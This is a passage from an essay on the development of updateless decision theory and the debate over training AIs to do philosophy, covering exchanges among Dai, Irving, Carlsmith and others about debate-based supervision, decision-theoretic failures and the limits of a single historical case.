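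Irving thought both examples supported him, since Newtonian physics is also wrong but works over an enormous range of cases. Dai objected that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories work, and asked what would happen to an AI that relied on Newtonian physics while adversaries looked for its mistakes. Irving answered that people noticed the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A debate might similarly establish that a theory doesn't apply to a question, even if nobody knows a better theory. He thought decision theory was at a similar stage, with older theories that fail in particular games and several proposed replacements, including variants of FDT, but no clear winner. Dai said the situation was far more confusing than that and referred him to his list of open problems.

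The history of UDT partly supports both. Irving is right that people can find a theory's limits without having its successor. Dai's urn example leads to an exact test of when updating is safe. But to apply the test, an agent has to know what its output affects, and when predictors or copies are involved, working that out is the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

The physics comparison also assumes that people can agree on what counts as a failure. Astronomers could see that a planet was in the wrong place, whereas causal decision theorists don't accept that two-boxing is a mistake. A debate might still show that experts disagree, which would be enough for many purposes. Irving acknowledged that it would not be enough if AIs were competing and only those with the better theory could succeed. Races to commit may be an example.

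Another participant questioned whether the problem had much to do with debate. In this participant's view, some questions have answers that just take a lot of work to find. Those questions cause trouble for debate, but they arise in technical subjects as well as in philosophy. Questions in ethics and decision theory have no answer to discover, so people have to deliberate about what they want, and no method of supervision could do that for them. The participant counted updatelessness among these questions because it comes down to choosing one's initial probabilities. This may be true of how far back an updateless agent should go, but it doesn't apply to the problem with two copies, where UDT1 failed by its own standard.

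### Training AIs to do philosophy

People still disagreed in 2026 about how much of philosophical method they need to understand in advance. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith argued that they don't need a full account. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AIs will have to do this constantly. He expects advanced AIs to be able to do it as humans would, but his main worry is whether they will be disposed to. He includes decision theory among the subjects in which mistakes could be catastrophic, because those mistakes could affect how AIs handle conflict and negotiation. Even so, he thinks people need to "take the next few steps well" but don't have to solve these subjects first or know what procedure would solve them.

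In the early work on UDT, Dai repaired his theory without any general account of how philosophers find mistakes. From 2011 on, however, the researchers had trouble telling which steps were good, and a general account might have helped them.

Carlsmith suggests training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially ones in which someone has to extend a concept to a new case in practice. LessWrong discussions are closer to this than most journal articles because they include objections, corrections and abandoned ideas. But someone would have to decide which examples were excellent, and a causal decision theorist might see the argument for paying Omega as an example of clever people reasoning badly.

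Dai raised a similar problem in reply to Carlsmith. He argued that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their beliefs and methods must be wrong. AI developers seem forced to choose between imposing one tradition on everyone and reproducing the whole mixture, and he found neither acceptable. He also doubted that human judgments would remain reliable once a superhuman system was optimizing for them, and he worried that an AI might look competent while lacking some important part of human philosophy.

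*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explores a more optimistic view. Williamson, a philosopher, holds that philosophy is a science like any other, with methods no stranger than those of mathematics or physics. He thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of people and does not depend on great visionaries. If he is right, AIs that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once.

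Much of the work on UDT fits Williamson's description. Nesov posed a problem, Dai answered it and later corrected his answer, and Slepnev wrote out a version that others could analyze. AI systems have since proved many results about programs that read each other's code. The essay still tentatively agrees with Dai, who finds it suspicious that the same AI methods should happen to work equally well for science and philosophy. A commenter added that logic gives an imperfect formal account of mathematics and Solomonoff induction gives one of science, but philosophy has nothing comparable. UDT isn't such an account, because it formalizes how an agent should choose, not how Dai came to prefer one theory of choice to another.

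In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman that would avoid the need for such an account. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving intuitions more or less weight, then put philosophical questions to whichever AI did best on questions with checkable answers. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about checkable questions might not be the best way to reason about philosophical ones. Decision theory gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. People who accept every theorem about FairBot still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so being good at the provable part of the subject doesn't settle the rest.

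A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* proposed a different remedy. The commenter argued that people reason badly when they go a long time without testing their ideas against reality, so someone who wants to understand philosophy should do hard practical things such as founding a company. Dai found this hard to make sense of and asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified that way. The work on UDT suggests that both were partly right. It went best when something other than opinion could show that an idea was wrong, but a payoff table or a proof was enough to do that.

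### The limits of one case

All this evidence comes from a single episode, which people remember because part of it succeeded. Other groups may have used the same methods on other subjects and produced nothing worth recording. Without knowing how many did, nobody can say how often these methods work.

Hindsight also makes UDT's development look more direct than it was. Dai's old posts on probability and copying now look like steps toward UDT, but in 2002 he had no way of knowing which of his ideas would matter. Many of the recollections that connect them are his own, some written years later. He also devised both the theory and the model of philosophy that the episode is supposed to illustrate. He has been unusually frank about his failures, but he may still misremember why an idea occurred to him.

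Christopher Meacham arrived at the updateless answer independently, at about the same time as Dai, while arguing against the view that a decision rule isn't to blame when agents who can't bind themselves suffer disasters. He did so without imagining a program, so imagining one wasn't necessary for finding the answer, although Dai might not have found it otherwise.
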